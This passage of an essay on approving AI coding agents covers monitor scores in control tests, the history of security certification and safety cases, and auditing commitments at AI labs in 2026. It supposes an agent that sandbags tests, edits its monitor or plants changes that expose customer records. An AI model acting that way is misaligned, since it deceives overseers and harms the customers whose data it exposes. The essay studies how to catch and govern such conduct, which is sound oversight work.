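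Competing for the best score creates further errors, because luck inflates the best score among many monitors, just as it inflates the best success rate among many attacks. If the company tests 20 monitors on 100 planted changes each, and all have a true detection rate of 85%, the best will probably score about 91%. The company should test the winner again on fresh changes before it announces an improvement.

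The score may also improve while the agent remains as dangerous as before. Engineers can tune the monitor to the red team's habits, managers whose bonuses depend on the score have a reason to hire a less inventive red team, and an agent can improve the score by holding back in tests. The company could keep the red team independent and bring in new attackers for any result that it plans to publish or use to decide the agent's permissions.

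A single score can also hide which harms get through. The company might cut the share that gets through from 19 in 100 to 10 in 100 by catching more small acts of damage, while still missing every change that exposes customer records. Separate scores for each kind of harm would show this.

Verendel's complaint also applies to this number, because nobody has shown that a better score in control tests leads to less harm in use. Researchers could start checking this with harms that are common enough to count. They could rank several monitors by how many planted changes each one catches, then see whether the ranking predicts which monitor catches the largest number of serious bugs in real changes over the next few months. If it doesn't, they would have little reason to trust the ranking for sabotage. If it does, the company could reasonably use the score to choose between two monitors, but it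 would still need a separate argument for letting the agent handle customer records at all.

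## How evidence becomes approval: certificates and safety cases

A manager deciding whether the agent may work near customer records can't wait for researchers to agree on how to measure security. American military offices had the same problem in the 1960s, when they began to share computers among people with different security clearances. Since then, institutions have approved systems mainly through certification or safety cases. In certification, an evaluator examines a system against a published standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

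### The Ware report

In 1967 the US Department of Defense formed a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation to find out how shared computers could protect classified information. The result was the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The task force thought existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not if some users had no clearance. It admitted that designers still had a lot to learn, and that for the time being a team of experts would have to judge each system separately.

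The task force still wanted someone to certify every system before it handled secrets. Design certification would establish that the safeguards worked as intended, and the task force recommended giving this job to a team separate from the system's designers, maintainers and users. Installation certification would establish that the safeguards were working on the machine in use and that the organisation's procedures supported them. Recertification would repeat some of these checks at intervals and after any malfunction or modification. For sensitive systems, the task force also wanted testers to attempt break-ins without warning.

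When the company with the million code changes has a red team test its monitor, it is doing part of a design certification. For an installation certification, someone would also have to check that the monitor covers every project and that reviewers read what they approve. A new version of the agent would require recertification.

### The Orange Book

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the US Department of Defense decided in the late 1970s to evaluate commercial products instead of relying on systems that contractors built for it. In 1981 it set up a computer security centre within the NSA, with Roger Schell as deputy director. In 1983 the centre published its criteria, which sorted products into seven classes. People called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

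| Class | What the product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing. It had failed to qualify for a higher class. |
| C1, C2 | Users control who may read their files. At C2, the system also records what each user does. |
| B1, B2, B3 | The system itself keeps secrets from people without clearance. Each class requires a stricter design and closer examination. |
| A1 | The same features as B3, plus a formal specification of the design and proofs about it. |

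The centre's own staff evaluated and rated the products, as the National Academies noted in *Computers at Risk* (1991). The government paid for this work, but vendors had to prepare the evidence, and Lipner describes the process as slow and costly for them.

Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalled a project that aimed for class A1. Its consistency checks often uncovered flaws in the specifications, the design or the running software, but the system's trusted core alone took 211,000 hours of labour, or more than 100 person-years. The developers shipped the product but never completed the evaluation. Their software did not move easily to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to repeat the process with a more portable version. An AI company that replaces its agent every few months would face this difficulty with each replacement.

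A rating meant that a product had certain features and that evaluators had examined them to a certain depth, not that an office using the product was secure. The criteria also included little on networks or on whether information was correct, because their main purpose was to keep information secret. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panellist on the C2 rating: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." That is one person's opinion, but a buyer who took C2 as a promise that the product would resist skilled attackers had certainly misread it.

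### The Common Criteria

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries replaced their separate standards with the Common Criteria, which distinguish what a product does from how closely evaluators examine it. The vendor states which threats the product should resist and under what conditions, sometimes using a profile written by a group of buyers. Evaluators then check the product against that statement at one of seven levels, from basic testing at level 1 to formal proofs about the design at level 7.

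A high level therefore indicates close scrutiny, not necessarily strong protection. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 under a profile that assumed users were not hostile. Even if the certificate was accurate, a bank could learn very little from it about how well the system would resist determined attackers.

The vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and a government body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's report. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that this gives vendors a reason to choose an undemanding laboratory. Governments license the laboratories and can withdraw a licence, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had done so. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

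### Two approved devices that failed

Murdoch and colleagues found that criminals could easily tamper with several of the terminals on which shoppers enter their card PINs. Vendors advertised some of these terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and the relevant requirements included resistance to this kind of tampering. Criminals were exploiting one model before the researchers published their work.

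The researchers then tried to learn what had gone wrong. They could not find out which laboratory had evaluated that model, and were refused a copy of the report, although both should have been public. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal but no government body had ever certified it. The British banking industry ran its own scheme and called the devices it approved "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would have noticed.

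The second device, the IBM 4758, protected banks' cryptographic keys and had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic equipment. Evaluators had thoroughly examined its physical defences and core software, and the rating was correct about everything it covered. But it did not cover the banking software that ran on top, and an attacker could extract keys through that software without defeating the physical defences. Ware's task force had warned in 1970 about combining certified and uncertified parts.

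A misleading certificate can also hurt people who never chose to rely on it. When customers disputed withdrawals, banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence that the system was sound. The banks often didn't disclose the certification reports, so customers' experts could not check them for gaps.

### What can be said for certificates

Critics picked these examples, so they don't show how often certified products fail, or whether uncertified ones do any better. In *A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification*, Maibaum and Wassyng argue that self-regulation of critical products does not work and that outside bodies must certify them. Ross Anderson's chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives an economic reason to doubt that competition will replace outside certification. A sensible user might want simple features and reasonable assurance, but vendors do better by adding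 features.

Standards also preserve lessons from past mistakes. *What might a science of certification look like* gives the example of the standard for aircraft software, which has been revised repeatedly. Rushby thinks this approach works well in stable or slowly changing fields, but less well when the problems or the solutions are new. With AI agents, both are new. A standard could still usefully require basic precautions, such as preventing the agent's account from editing the monitor, but nobody has enough experience to write a checklist that would establish that an agent is safe.

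### A safety case for the company's agent

A safety case doesn't require a complete standard, because the people responsible for the system have to argue that it is safe themselves. The method spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that North Sea operators submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation.

Suppose the company wants to make this claim: "Until 31 March, the current version of the agent can work on our software, except the code that handles customer records, without exposing those records." A short safety case might look like this.

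| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the records or change the code that handles them. | A proof about the permission rules and a weekly check of the settings. | An administrator may grant an exception between checks. |
| No code that the agent may change can reach the records. | An outside team spent two weeks trying to reach dummy records through that code, and failed. | The team may have missed a route. |
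| If there is a route, the monitor and reviewers will probably stop the agent from using it. | The protocol stopped 81 in 100 harmful changes planted by the red team. | The agent may know better attacks. |
| After one confirmed attempt, the company will suspend every copy of the agent within ten minutes. | Three unannounced drills. | The company cannot recover records that have already leaked. |

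The case depends mainly on the first two sub-claims. If both are true, a harmful change cannot expose the records even if everyone misses it. Suppose the company is 95% sure of each, and its reasons for doubt are unrelated. Then the chance that at least one is false is about 10%. If so, an agent that tries to expose the records has a 19% chance of succeeding before the company catches and suspends it. Multiplying 10% by 19% gives a risk of about 2%.

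The 95% figures are judgements, not measurements, and the calculation would be wrong if one mistake could defeat several safeguards. For example, the exception that opened the records might also let the agent edit the monitor. But writing the case this way shows where more work would help. Moving the records to a separate network might help more than improving the monitor, because it would reduce the doubt about the second sub-claim.

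The safety case also shows what follows if some of the evidence fails. If the red team finds an attack that gets past the monitor 90% of the time, the estimated risk rises from about 2% to about 9%, and the managers can decide whether to restrict the agent further. If they had only a certificate confirming that the company had a monitor and had tested it, they would have to work out the consequences from scratch. The company should also agree in advance that a new version of the agent, a new permission or a successful break-in will end the approval early.

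### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in October 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance anyone had to find those flaws.

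An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. If its agent has run for a year without a known incident and a launch date is approaching, whoever writes the safety case will be under pressure to conclude that the agent is safe. A long document with hundreds of references may make the effect of that pressure harder to notice. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming the system was safe.

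The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the work without examining it properly. Even an independent reviewer will approve a bad argument if it is well organised and the reviewer checks only that every hazard has an entry and every entry has a reference.

A useful challenger tries to show that the claim is false. In the company's case, the challenger might look for a route to the records that the outside team missed, or write a short opposing case for why the records will leak. The challenger needs time, access to the system and to earlier drafts, and the authority to delay approval. The main benefit is that the challenger, unlike the people who wrote the case, has no reason to stop looking once it seems convincing.

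### Approval inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced them, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

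These are good things to put in a safety case because someone can check them. It is harder to decide who should judge the whole argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. However conscientious these people may be, they work for or govern a company that wants to release its models.

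OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, all of which caused problems in the Common Criteria cases.

### Six companies and their auditors

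On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

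The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will arrive a month before the standards are due, which could be useful if companies let them criticise the drafts. But the standards are internal, so a company could pass its audit by setting low ones, much as a vendor under the Common Criteria can choose an undemanding threat model.

Finding good auditors may also be difficult, and six of the richest companies in the field now have less than a month to hire them. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), reported that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards for testing capabilities could lead assessors to design their studies inconsistently.

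### What auditors could check now

An auditor can check many of the facts a safety case depends on without a mature science. At OpenAI, an auditor could order a halt without warning and time how long the model keeps producing output. At the company with the million code changes, an auditor could try to edit the monitor from the agent's account, find out whether any projects lack monitoring, and compare the version the red team tested with the one in use. These checks resemble the installation certification that Ware's task force wanted and that later schemes largely left out.

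With more time, auditors could repeat the red team's test with planted changes of their own and review the complete record of that test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will grant considerable access. The participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see private information about how the companies monitored AI use.

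No auditor can yet certify that a model is aligned or that its safeguards will withstand every attack. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models for misalignment, as the accord expects, even if the auditor can't confirm that the monitoring would detect it. Unless the audit report makes this distinction clear, readers may take confirmation that the monitoring exists as confirmation that it works, a mistake like the one some buyers made with C2.

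### Rewarding safety instead of compliance

The most obvious reform is to limit companies' freedom to choose their own auditors. Murdoch and colleagues suggest limiting manufacturers' choice of laboratory when other people have to rely on the certificate. A public body could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Lehane also supported a California bill that would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors.

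Publication needs similar protection. In METR's exercise, the companies approved which private information it could disclose. This protects secrets, but readers can't tell whether a company withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. An outside referee could settle disputes over what to withhold. The public report should at least name the auditor, state what the audit covered and list the sub-claims the auditor could not check.

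Companies should also be able to admit doubts without being punished. If a safety case with five stated doubts fails and one with none passes, companies will soon stop writing doubts down. A better rule would be for reviewers to ask what the company is doing about each doubt, and to treat a case that states no doubts as unfinished.

A public body could also test the auditors by having a company hide a few known flaws in a copy of its safeguards and counting how many each auditor finds. Auditors who regularly miss these flaws should lose their place on the approved list, which would make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor.
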